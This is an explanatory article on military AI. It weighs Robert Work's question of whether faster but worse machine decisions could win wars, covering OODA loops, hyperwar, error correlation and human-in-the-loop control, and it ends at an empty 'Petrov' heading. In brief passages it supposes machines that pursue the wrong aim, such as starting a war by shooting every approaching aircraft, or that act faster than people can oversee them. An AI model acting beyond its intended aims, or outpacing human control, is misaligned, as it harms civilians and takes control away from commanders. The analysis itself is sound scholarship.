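# Speed versus judgement in military AI: can faster but worse machine decisions be decisive?

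## Robert Work's question and the argument behind it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort sensor data, suggest targets, steer drones and, in some defensive systems, fire before a person could react. Software does much of this faster than people can, but it also makes mistakes, including some that no person would make. Defence planners therefore disagree about whether a force that hands its combat decisions to fast, fallible machines could beat one that keeps slower people in charge. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, posed the problem as a question in May 2016, and most arguments since then address some part of that question.

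Work spent 27 years in the Marine Corps before turning to defence analysis. He was deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-in-command, from May 2014 to July 2017, according to *Robert Work*, a biography from the US defence-industry association NDIA. In that post he promoted what he called the Third Offset strategy. He explained in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, an April 2016 speech in Brussels, that an offset makes up for an opponent's strengths without matching his forces tank for tank. In the 1950s the United States offset the larger Soviet armies with battlefield nuclear weapons. That advantage ended once the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity, so from 1975 the Pentagon turned to guided munitions and the "battle networks" that direct them. A battle network has sensors, a command layer that decides how to use their information, and weapons that carry out the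 decision. Work's example was Britain's air defence during the Blitz, with its radars and lookouts, underground command posts, and Spitfires and Hurricanes. The third offset would put AI and autonomy inside such networks.

Work thought the American lead was running out. Four months earlier, in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he had said that at least two large states were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided munitions. He did not expect AI to restore the lead for long, because commercial companies were developing it and everybody would be able to get it. The advantage would go to whoever organised the same components best. Part of organising them is settling how much the machines may decide alone. Work's public position, as he told the Brussels audience, was that in the American conception humans would "always be the ones who make decisions on lethal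 force". He allowed for one kind of case in which the machine has to act by itself. If 60 missiles are on the way, no person can sort them out in time, so people decide beforehand to switch the defence on, and the machine follows its programming.

### What Work asked in May 2016

On 30 March 2016, Robert Work said that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how best to compete. AFP's *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) took this as a hint that American policy could change if enemies had fewer qualms.

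About a month later, on 2 May, Work gave the keynote at the Global Strategy Forum of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The programme, *2016 Global Strategy Forum* (Atlantic Council, 2016), announced a speech on the Third Offset "and how artists can help with it". An official photograph, *DSD speaks at Atlantic Council Global Strategy Forum* (Cadiz, 2016), shows him in conversation with August Cole, who directed the council's Art of the Future project. That setting probably explains his reference to the Terminator films. He asked the audience to imagine that America's competitors "go to Terminators", the films' killer robots, while American machines still only help people. If the Terminators then proved "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad, how would we respond?"

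His other remarks that day tended to favour human judgement. *Iron Man, Not Terminator*, Breaking Defense's news report of the event, omitted his question and focused on his taste in science fiction, but it recorded his advice for training young officers. He said they should never believe that the computer is always right. "Trust your judgment," he told them, and he doubted that the best commander would be the one who listened to the machine all the time. He preferred the model of the suit in *Iron Man*, where software makes the wearer far more capable and leaves him in control.

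The meaning of "Terminator" varies here. In a 2018 speech, Work used it for a weapon with artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with something like the full range of human thought, and said that the Pentagon did not want one (Defense One, *Pentagon Doesn’t Want Real Artificial Intelligence In War, Former Official Says*, 2018). The 2016 question also applies to much simpler machines. It contrasts machines that help a person decide with machines that make the decision themselves, which even a fairly stupid machine can do.

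By August 2016 Work's colleague Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, had turned much the same idea into a prediction. He described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed by itself, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. He said that automating the last step would take nothing, that others would do it, and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage if we don't". Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) also reported Kendall's account of how he and Work differed. Work held that, at least in the near future, humans with machines would make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall said this might be right, but he did not know for how long. Three Army leaders politely replied that American soldiers would continue to protect civilians, and a Pentagon spokesman added that Kendall had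 not proposed a change of policy.

### How the question came to look like a remark of 2021

Many readers know the question from *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021), an article by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. The article, published in June 2021, quotes the question in full, but its endnote dates it to 2 May 2016 and cites the forum's webcast. Scharre had already quoted the same words, dated May 2016, in his October 2018 slides, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*. There they appear between quotations from Kendall and from General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and lead up to a slide headed "The Terminator Dilemma".

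In the 2021 article, Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race, since by one estimate the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. He worried more about a competition in speed. Given the limits of AI at the time, he wrote, people and machines together would make the best decisions, but machines alone are faster, and countries might "feel compelled" to automate more of their operations to keep pace. He used Work's question to sum up this problem, which he called a security dilemma, a situation in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Work had asked what the United States should do if a rival's machines were quicker, whereas Scharre feared that all sides would end up worse off, with leaders unable to limit or end a war that their own forces were fighting faster than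 they could follow.

The wording has also changed slightly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Scharre recalled the question from memory and said the rivals' "decisions are bad, but they're faster". This assumes the decisions are bad, while Work's original wording, "even if they're bad", left that open.

Work's remarks on military AI in 2021 were rather different. He was then vice chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Congress had created it in 2018 to consider how AI could serve national security (JURIST, *US commission recommends against banning AI military weapons*, 2021). After two days of public discussion that January, Work said he expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people do in battle, and so to reduce casualties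 from misidentified targets. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said (Dastin and Dave, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, 2021). The hypothesis is about accuracy rather than speed, and the duty is to find out whether it is true. People sometimes shorten this to a moral imperative to build the weapons.

In its draft report, the commission also wanted AI to help forces "decide, and execute faster and more efficiently", according to The Defense Post, while a member from Microsoft warned that pressure to build quick-reacting machines could escalate conflicts. The final report, in March, advised against a global ban on autonomous weapons because Russian or Chinese commitments to one "likely would be empty ones", as quoted in The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021). In April,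 Work suggested giving commanders an AI adviser on how to use such systems, comparable to the military lawyers already on their staffs, USNI News' *Artificial Intelligence Advocate Could Help Commanders in Battle* (2021) reported.

He made his strongest statement in an interview that November for Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"*: "The side with the best algorithms is going to have a decisive advantage." He expected networks of people and machines to work at extremely high speed and make battle networks without AI obsolete, and he cited a Pentagon war game in which junior officers with AI had beaten veterans without it. By then he sat on the advisory board of a company that sold AI to the government, a possible source of bias. His forecast doesn't imply that faster but worse decisions would win, because he attributed the advantage to the best algorithms rather than the fastest,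 and the battle networks he described still included people.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then attacks it. A decision support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to approve. Axios compared this kind of AI to an aide-de-camp, who makes sense of the reports and offers the commander options.

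Either kind of machine may take over part of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. In Brussels, Work listed these steps as "find-fix-finish", a military shorthand, followed by assessing the result and passing on what the force has learned. He thought machines could help with every step. A force can therefore speed up most of its kill chain and still leave the order to fire with a person.

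A second set of terms describes where that person stands. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action. A human *on* the loop watches the machine and can only intervene to stop it. If people can do neither in time, they are *out* of the loop. Ship and missile defences such as the American Aegis and Patriot have human-on-the-loop modes, and according to Scharre's 2018 slides, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that fire under human supervision. The Harpy leaves people out of the loop by design. People can also end up out of the loop unintentionally, when events move too fast for a supervisor to stop the machine. Decision support has a similar problem. Axios questioned how free commanders would be to reject a machine's recommendations in a war that runs at the machine's pace, even if a person formally approved every strike.

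The borders between these categories are not settled. In 2016 Kendall asked whether humans still have meaningful control when a person sends a missile to search a few hundred square metres and it picks out and attacks an armoured vehicle. He did not answer. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that no international forum has an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. American policy rests on a 2012 directive, which the Pentagon revised as *DoDD 3000.09* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). It applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon mistakenly thought the original banned autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups mistakenly suspected a secret stockpile of killer robots. Scharre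 told 80,000 Hours that senior officers like to say "in the loop", but that the phrase is not official policy.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the definition should also change, to count software that runs a whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, the fast-deciding machine in Work's question might be software rather than a robot.

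### The speed argument

Work's question is short because it leaves the reasoning to the listener. Spelled out, the reasoning that would make a rival's fast, bad machines a reason for alarm runs as follows:

1. Machines decide faster than people.
2. Their decisions are worse than people's in some respect.
3. In some fights, the gain in speed outweighs the loss of quality.
4. Winning fights of that kind can settle a war.
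5. A rival will accept the trade and hand such decisions to machines.
6. Other militaries must then match the rival or lose.

This chain of six claims is the speed argument. Work asserts none of them in his question. He supposes that a rival has automated and that its machines turn out to be faster, allows that their decisions may be bad, and asks what follows. Kendall did assert something close to the fifth and sixth claims. People who cite Work's question as a warning usually have the whole chain in mind, but the claims need quite different kinds of evidence.

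The first two premises together create a trade-off between speed and quality. Decision speed is the time from receiving information to committing to an action, and decision quality is how well the decision serves the decider's aims, given what the decider could have known. If machines were both faster and better, there would be no trade-off, and the case for them would be the one Work made in January 2021. Whether a decision is worse can also depend on whose aims it is judged by. Kendall expected rivals to be quicker partly because they would take less care over civilians. Those decisions are worse by American standards, but they may serve the aims of a government that cares little about civilians just as well as slower ones would, in which case that government gains speed without losing quality.

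The third premise applies the argument to combat. Work had already accepted it in a limited form, since a missile defence that waits for a person would respond too late. His question matters only if there are other fights like that. The fourth premise then has to extend the result from an engagement to a whole war. This step is easy to miss because people use "decisive" for both. An advantage is strategically decisive only if it settles the outcome of a war or crisis, so speed would have to win the fights that settle it. A navy might need automatic fire to survive a missile salvo and still lose the war over something that took months to decide.

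The fifth premise is about what rivals believe, so it could be true even if the third were false. A government might automate because it wrongly expects speed to win, or for reasons that have little to do with speed. Work offered one such reason in 2015, hypothesising that authoritarian regimes regard people as the weak link and "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". He cited as evidence Soviet plans for a fully automated strike system and a forecast by Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff, that a fully robotic unit able to operate independently might soon exist.

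The sixth premise moves from "how would we respond?" to "we must do the same", which does not follow from the first five. A military that faces faster machines might copy them, but it might also try to make their speed useless, or speed up everything except the final decision. In 2015, Work himself favoured people working with machines. When asked whether the United States had any advantage that its rivals could not copy, he said that its people gave it a marked advantage at the start, but he would not promise that it would last.

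## What it means to decide faster

The speed argument starts from the claim that machines decide faster than people. Hardly anyone disputes this for narrow tasks, such as working out from a radar track whether an object is heading for a ship. But a decision has no effect on the enemy until a person or machine carries it out, and people who praise speed in war often mean more than quick decisions.

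Decision speed covers only the time up to the commitment to act. Tempo is how fast a force completes whole cycles of sensing, deciding and acting, compared with its opponent. It includes the time a drone needs to reach the area and a gun crew needs to load. Because tempo is relative, a force can also raise it by slowing the enemy. A third measure is how fast effects reach the battlefield. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres, however quickly somebody ordered the launch.

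In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work said the aim went beyond faster decisions to "achieving effects on the battlefield faster", and he called common data standards critical to that goal. He described machines that pass information to each other while a person watches the flow and steps in when there is something to decide. Much of the time saved in his description comes from better connections between machines, and a person still makes the important decisions.

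### Where the minutes go

Suppose a kill chain takes 60 minutes, 10 of which are spent deciding whether to strike. A machine that decides instantly cuts the chain to 50 minutes, so a force that could run it 24 times a day can now run it about 29 times. In general, if deciding takes up a fraction *f* of the chain, making it instantaneous makes the chain 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. This is the most that faster decisions alone can speed up the chain, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law.

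Removing the person can speed up the chain more when the other steps are shorter. Project Convergence, a series of US Army experiments, showed that automation could bring a tenfold increase in speed, according to a National Academies workshop report. If automation cut the other 50 minutes of the example to 5, the chain would take 15 minutes, and the person would account for two thirds of that time. Removing the person would then make the chain three times as fast. Automating everything except the final decision therefore gives a military a stronger reason to automate that too. At the workshop, Lieutenant General Hinote of the US Air Force doubted whether automation would save commanders time, and whether they would use that time well.

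These sums assume that the machine decides as well as the person. To compare them when their accuracy differs, suppose that a wrong decision means starting the chain again. The average time per success is the length of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. In the original chain, a person who is right nine times in ten needs about 67 minutes per success. The instant machine, whose attempts take 50 minutes, is faster only if it is right more than 75 percent of the time. In the shortened chain, the person needs about 17 minutes per success and the machine's attempts take 5, so the machine is faster if it is right more than 30 percent of the time. This illustrates the third premise of the speed argument, and shows that the accuracy the machine needs depends heavily on how long the other steps take. The calculation counts only time, and leaves out wasted missiles and anyone the machine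 kills by mistake.

When a decision has a deadline, a less accurate machine can outperform a person who would decide too late. Suppose a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to identify it and fire. A machine that stops 60 percent of such missiles is a poor defence, but the person stops none, however accurate they would have been with more time. With 40 seconds of warning, a person who stops 90 percent becomes the better choice.

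A fast but less accurate machine is better than no defence only if firing by mistake does little harm. Suppose that one radar track in a hundred is a missile, and that the machine stops 60 percent of missiles but wrongly fires on 2 percent of the other tracks. Over a thousand tracks it will, on average, stop six of the ten missiles and fire at about 20 harmless aircraft. Most captains would rather leave such a machine off in peacetime. They can switch it on when an attack is likely, as crews do with automated air defences already in service, and they may have hours to make that decision.

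### Boyd's loop

Saving minutes is a fairly modest benefit. The larger claims for speed come mostly from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who died in 1997. Boyd flew in Korea at the end of the war, then taught fighter tactics for six years. He never lost his standing $40 bet that he could get behind any pilot within 40 seconds, according to the introduction to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a collection of the briefings he gave in retirement.

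Boyd's best-known idea is the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one observes), deciding and acting. He had noticed that in air combat the aircraft able to switch more quickly from one manoeuvre to another had the advantage, and he extended the idea to whole armies. A slide reproduced in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010) recommends operating "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better still, getting inside their loop.

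Getting inside an opponent's loop roughly means changing the situation faster than the opponent can respond. If one side changes it every 10 minutes and the other needs 15 minutes to notice a change, understand it and respond, every response is designed for a situation that no longer exists. The slower side sees its actions fail without knowing why, trusts its own understanding less and hesitates longer the next time. Boyd expected this to end in confusion, panic and collapse. If the changes came every 20 minutes, the slower side would have five minutes to spare each time and the confusion would not build up. Boyd therefore had in mind a larger benefit than a shorter kill chain, because each round makes the next one easier to win.

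Boyd found the pattern in the American F-86 fighter's record against the MiG-15 in Korea, in Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe and in the German blitzkrieg of 1940. The quicker side won in all three cases, so they cannot show how often the quicker side loses. The idea still influenced the US Army's 1982 doctrine, the Marine Corps' 1989 manual and the networked warfare that American planners promoted in the 1990s, according to Raska (2025) in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*.

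### Orientation and haste

Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, writes that Boyd never claimed that going through any loop more quickly gives a decisive advantage, and never drew the simple circle that appears in most accounts of his work. It is easy to see where the popular view that the faster loop wins came from, because one of Boyd's slides reads, "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." A busy reader could take this to mean acting quickly, which is a different skill from handling change.

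The simple circular OODA loop also describes armies badly. Richards quotes a British officer, Jim Storr, who calculated that a division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, so one loop should last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster than that. Storr concluded that "there is no OODA loop". He explained that divisions can react faster because a force observes, orients and acts all the time, and makes decisions now and then.

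This objection mostly doesn't apply to Boyd's own drawing, which he published only in 1995 in *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. Orientation sits in the middle and shapes both what people observe and what they decide. An arrow also runs directly from orientation to action, bypassing the decision. Richards thinks most actions in a fight should take this route, as when a trained crew recognises an ambush and reacts without an order. If he is right, a machine that speeds up deciding speeds up a step that a good force often skips.

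Better orientation can also beat a faster loop. *Speed versus Quickness* gives an invented example in which side B has the faster loop, but side A can monitor how B understands the situation and B cannot do the same to A. A then controls the pace, and B's speed helps only if A fails to press its advantage. For the same reason, slowing down sometimes helps, and insurgents often do it against richer armies. Richards also cites a 1995 study of car makers, which found that a company can shorten the total design time by making sure it never has to revisit a decision, even if each one takes longer. According to *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), the advantage in Boyd's scheme comes from relative tempo or a varied rhythm, and a force that is always fast is at least predictable in its speed.

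### What happens when AI runs the loop

The loop has become a standard way to explain what AI will do for armies, but several scholars think it is a bad one. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, points out that Boyd's model came from duels between two pilots in similar aircraft. An army contains many people working at different paces, and its opponent may not make decisions in the same way. Daniels also worries that a side can run its loop so fast that it loses touch with the enemy's. In the earlier example, a machine that changed the situation every second would make 900 changes before the other side could respond once. The enemy would miss nearly all of them, so they would do little to confuse it.

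Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, focuses on the loop's orientation step. He accepts that the loop is an analogy rather than a tested theory, and reports that some critics think it impossible to falsify. But he agrees with Boyd that observations mean little until somebody puts them in context, which in war includes the commander's intentions and the politics of the conflict. He doubts that machine learning can do this reliably. He also borrows the idea of tight coupling from Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents. In a tightly coupled system, each step sets off the next too quickly for anyone to recover from a failure. Johnson thinks that confining AI to tactical decisions would not solve the problem, because they can have strategic consequences.

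Raska is more hopeful about the advantages but expects a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability each reinterpret the same event and commanders lose track of what happened. With a fast decision loop, forces would then act on a misunderstanding sooner.

These arguments rest on concepts and history, and none of the three scholars tested them in an experiment. AI has also improved much since 2021 and 2022, so the doubts about what machines can recognise or understand need testing on current systems. The point about timing is stronger because it would apply even to a perfect machine. Boyd's ideas are also difficult to use as an argument for automation because he wanted to produce fear and panic, which software does not feel. If both sides automate, bad data may still mislead the enemy's machines, but only the people behind them could suffer the psychological collapse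 that was supposed to make speed so valuable.

The attraction of fast, automated command is also older than the technology. *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (Reynolds 2022) begins with General William Westmoreland, who predicted in a 1969 speech that commanders would work on a closely watched, automated battlefield. Reynolds calls this a dream that never seems to die. His later research, as summarised in CISAC's *From Heroes to Machines*, connects such visions to soldiers' shared beliefs about how wars should be fought. This is a reason for caution about the fifth premise of the speed argument, because a military may automate when speed fits its idea of a proper war, whatever the evidence.

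### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, took the idea of a faster loop to its limit in their 2017 article "On Hyperwar". They gave a new meaning to "hyperwar", which in the Second World War had referred to fighting in many parts of the globe at once. In their later book, they define it as conflict in which "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that a cycle takes almost no time. People would set broad aims, and machines would plan, carry out the plan and adapt it.

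They expect several advantages besides speed. Software is easy to copy, so an army could have as many tactical decision-makers as it wanted. Machines could bring scattered weapons together against one point, overwhelm a larger force there before it could reinforce, and disperse again. Robot soldiers would need only energy and ammunition, which would simplify supply.

Their evidence is thin. Their main empirical example is psychological research on judges who decided appeals wrongly when they were short of glucose. This suggests that tired people make worse decisions, which concerns the quality of decisions rather than their speed. In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain mentioned militias that had flown commercial drones into air-defence radars, but humans piloted those drones, and he asked readers to imagine the autonomous version.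 He was also selling AI at the time. Even so, he did not recommend removing people as fast as possible. He said that too little human control too soon would endanger safety, while too much would leave a force at the mercy of enemies with faster decision loops.

The "battlefield singularity" is the point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Commanders would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping final authority but taking no part in most individual decisions, and machines would do most of the fighting. The idea comes from China, where it is associated with the military writer Chen Hanghui. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) introduced it to many English-speaking readers and attributed it to certain thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

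The Go program AlphaGo impressed these writers. In spring 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and the PLA held high-level seminars about the match. One commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. But Go is a strange choice of evidence for a claim about speed. The players take turns, so a player who moves sooner gets no extra moves, and both can see the whole board. AlphaGo won because it chose better moves. Chinese analysts also studied Deep Green, an American project of the mid-2000s that aimed to predict the course of a battle and keep ahead of the enemy's decisions, but the project's aims don't show that it could do either. Kania herself noted the PLA's tendency towards perhaps irrational enthusiasm, along with warnings in its own literature that AI is not all-powerful.

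People often use "hyperwar" and "singularity" together, as Scharre does in *Hyperwar*, but the predictions differ slightly. A government could choose to fight a hyperwar by taking its own people out of most decisions. The singularity would be a condition of the battlefield, and it would trouble a slower army whether or not that army wanted to automate. The singularity is also easier to test for, because one can check whether people still keep up in any kind of combat. In missile defence, people sometimes cannot keep up. For war as a whole, Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that militaries were moving slowly towards a singularity but that it would take decades.

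### Two questions to ask

Whether faster decisions will win a particular fight depends partly on whether deciding is the slowest step. If it is not, the time taken by the other steps limits the gain (Amdahl's law), and the money may be better spent on faster missiles or better radios. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* similarly limits its case for automation to a specific class of decisions, those in which the difference in speed between attack and defence settles the result. It leaves planning, intelligence analysis and much else to people.

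Boyd's compounding advantage from faster decisions requires an enemy who is trying to respond to what this particular force does. *Initial Thoughts On Boyd* (2019) contrasts this with financial markets, where each trader responds to the sum of what everybody does. A faster trader still makes more money, but the others do not become steadily more confused, so the benefit is "constant rather than cascading".

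In a dogfight, deciding is often the slowest step and the opponent reacts to what the pilot does, which is why Boyd's idea fits it so well. With a missile 20 seconds away, deciding is also the slowest step, but a missile on a fixed course does not react to the defender, so a fast machine may save the ship without disorienting anybody. For a general preparing an offensive over several weeks, moving fuel and ammunition takes far longer than choosing where to attack, so an instant decision would hardly bring the date forward. But the enemy is watching the preparations and will move his reserves to wherever he expects the attack, so the general may do better to spend another day misleading him.

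## What makes a decision worse

The second premise of the speed argument is that machines decide worse than people in some respect. A lower score, such as 90 percent right instead of 95, is not enough to judge this, because two machines with the same score can do very different amounts of harm, and a good decision can still have a bad result.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The quality of a decision depends on what the person could have known when she made it. Suppose a convoy commander knows that ambushes happen on 10 percent of trips along the coast road and 40 percent of trips through the hills. Taking the coast road is a good decision and taking the hill road is a bad one, even if she is unlucky and drives into an ambush on the coast while a colleague is lucky and gets through the hills safely.

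Judging the quality of decisions by their outcomes requires many decisions. If one person errs 5 percent of the time and another 10 percent, a standard statistical test needs about 430 decisions from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A missile-defence crew can make that many in a simulator, but no government will ever have that many decisions from real nuclear attacks.

Even with hindsight, people can disagree about whether a decision was bad. In February 1973 a Libyan airliner strayed over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel then occupied, and an Israeli general had to decide how to respond. Klein (1993), a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, describes his reasoning. The general was willing to believe it was a commercial flight off course, but the pilot seemed to pretend to land and then fled west. The general tried to imagine why an honest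 pilot would do that, found no plausible story and concluded that the flight was not legitimate. Israeli fighters brought it down, and more than 100 people died. Klein thinks it is hard to name a better way to have made the decision, even knowing the result.

The general had to judge both what the aircraft was and what would follow if he was wrong. Suppose he was 90 percent sure that the flight was hostile, and that stopping it meant killing everyone on board. Then stopping it was right only if letting a hostile aircraft escape was more than a ninth as bad as killing a planeload of civilians, a comparison he could not settle with more radar data.

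### Prediction and judgement

The general's two problems match the distinction between prediction and judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, take from economics. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting. Judgement means specifying the payoffs, or how good or bad each possible result would be. A decision needs both, along with data to start from and an action at the end.

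Machine learning has made prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to increase demand for the good data and judgement that go with it. If an analyst used to find 20 possible targets a day and software now finds 2,000, somebody has to judge whether each one is worth destroying.

The exception is when people can specify the judgement beforehand. Some medical diagnoses always lead to the same treatment, so a machine that makes the diagnosis has in effect made the decision. With diabetes or depression, the treatment depends on the patient, so a doctor has to judge each case. A ship's crew can decide in advance to shoot at anything on course to hit the ship, but soldiers at a checkpoint would struggle to list in advance every reason to hold their fire.

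In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay compare military tasks by how clear the goals are and how plentiful the data are. Where the goals are clear and data are plentiful, as in much of logistics, they expect machines to take over. Where the judgement is difficult and data are scarce, as in strategy, people keep the advantage. Intelligence work often has plenty of data but difficult judgements, which suits people and machines working together. A clear goal with poor data is the dangerous combination, because the machine has exact instructions about what to hit but misidentifies it. Fast, bad decisions are most likely in this case, since the clear goal makes the decision easy to automate and the poor data make it wrong. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

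That conclusion holds only while machines cannot supply the judgement too. In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that machines do not understand why their predictions matter. This fitted the image classifiers of the time better than it fits current language models, which can discuss the stakes of a decision at length. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours suggested to Scharre that such a model might have enough context to judge a nuclear warning as well as a careful officer. He replied that it might, but questioned how reliably. Nobody has training data for a real surprise attack, and there is no good way to measure whether a model would recognise one. A model's explanation may also differ from what produced its answer. Scharre preferred to have the model argue that an alarm is false and list things for people to check, such as whether somebody has loaded a training tape.

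Part of this disagreement arises because people use "judgement" both for deciding which outcomes matter and for noticing that a situation is not what it seems. The second skill is prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, because it fills in missing information, and machines can get better at it. They can also get better at predicting what a commander would want. But even if a machine predicted a government's wishes perfectly, the government would still be deciding which outcomes matter. How far the machine may act on goals of its own depends on how much authority people give it, not on how capable it is.

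### Errors of different sizes

An average error rate doesn't show how large the errors are. Suppose machine A makes a mistake in one decision out of 10 and loses one vehicle each time. Machine B makes a mistake in one decision out of 1,000 and loses 100 vehicles each time. Both lose a tenth of a vehicle per decision on average. In a trial of 200 decisions, A will make about 20 mistakes, which its developers can study and correct. B has an 82 percent chance of making none, so it will probably look much better than A.

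Rare errors matter most when nobody can undo them. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (2021), Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues ask whether it is worth automating the use of deadly force on predictions made with 99 percent confidence if the 1 percent that are wrong would probably have irreversible strategic consequences. If a military acted on 100 independent predictions, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance of at least one error would be about 63 percent.

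A machine can also recognise everything correctly and pursue the wrong aim. Better accuracy would not prevent this, and more speed would bring the harm sooner. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that commanders can give people vague guidance, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to interpret it on the spot. A machine given only a precise instruction to defend itself might start a war by shooting accurately at every aircraft that came too close.

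People pursue the wrong aims too. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built an intelligence system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Scharre said the KGB judged its officers by how much they reported, so the officers fed the system bogus data.

### A hundred officers and a hundred copies

A military that deploys many copies of a machine also copies its mistakes. If each of 100 officers independently makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time, five will be wrong on average, and more than ten will be wrong only about 1 percent of the time. If 100 units instead use copies of one model that fails in 5 percent of situations, and all of them face the same situation, the average is still five errors, but either every unit fails or none does. The chance that all 100 units fail together is 5 percent. For the officers, that chance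 is 0.05 to the power of 100, which is effectively zero.

Whether officers or machines do better depends on how many mistakes the force can survive. If a force loses the battle when 20 of its units go wrong, the officers almost never lose, while the machines lose one battle in 20. But if the units guard a ceasefire line, where a single wrong shot would restart the war, the machines do better because their errors happen together. All hundred machines decide correctly 95 percent of the time, while all hundred officers do so only 0.6 percent of the time.

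In real forces, errors fall between independent and perfectly correlated. Officers share some errors because they attend the same schools and read the same mistaken intelligence reports, while copies of a model don't always err together because they see the battlefield from different places. If any two deciders' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of errors made by *n* deciders with an error rate of *p* has a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). For a hundred deciders who err 5 percent of the time, the standard deviation is about 2 errors when *ρ* is 0 and 22 when *ρ* is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 7. Putting an officer beside each machine helps less if the officers accept its output without enough checking (automation bias), because their errors then become correlated as well.

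An enemy who learns what fools one copy can try to create the same situation for all of them, which would push the error rate above 5 percent. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to do this sort of thing by poisoning the machine's data or changing the problem it is good at solving. But a military can send a corrected model to every unit at once, while retraining a hundred officers takes months.

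### Fast systems in unexpected events

A system's error rate also applies only to conditions like those it was tested in. Simpson and colleagues argue that this creates a "fragility trap" for militaries that automate command. Developers train a system on past or simulated events and optimise it to respond quickly. As it gets better at handling those events, people hand it more decisions. When something happens that is unlike those events, the system misreads it but goes on recommending actions as fast as before.

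They illustrate the misreading with a model that assigns each new observation to the nearest cluster, such as "exercise" or "probable attack". Suppose normal observations lie within a distance of 1 from the centre of their cluster, and a new one lies 10 from the centre of "exercise" and 100 from the centre of "probable attack". The new observation resembles neither, but a model that only compares the two distances may rate "exercise" as ten times more likely, which is about 91 percent confidence.

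Experienced people have some protection against this, because they form expectations and notice when events violate them. In one of Klein's cases, a fire commander thought he had a small fire in a laundry chute and sent crews upstairs to get above it. They reported that they were too late, and he then saw smoke from under the roof. He realised the whole building was at risk, stopped fighting the fire, called for more help and began search and rescue. Developers can give a machine a similar check by designing it to hold back when an observation is unlike the data used to develop it. But holding back takes time or brings in a person, so a military that prizes speed has a reason to make the check less sensitive.

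According to Simpson and colleagues, a model can be retrained often and still be wrong. Training it on simulated wars builds in the assumptions of the military that designed the simulations, so the model will misidentify an enemy who fights in a way nobody simulated.

Simpson and colleagues tested no system and do not estimate how often such surprises happen. Newer models have learned from a much wider range of material, so fewer events will be entirely unfamiliar to them. Human commanders are surprised too, and Klein warns that quick recognition can give them tunnel vision when they try to anticipate an enemy's plans. The argument is strongest for decisions that are rare and irreversible, since nobody can collect the experience needed to make a machine reliable at them. Simpson and colleagues accept that missile defence may need full machine control, but write that approving a hypersonic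 attack requires context more than speed.

### Petrov's five missiles

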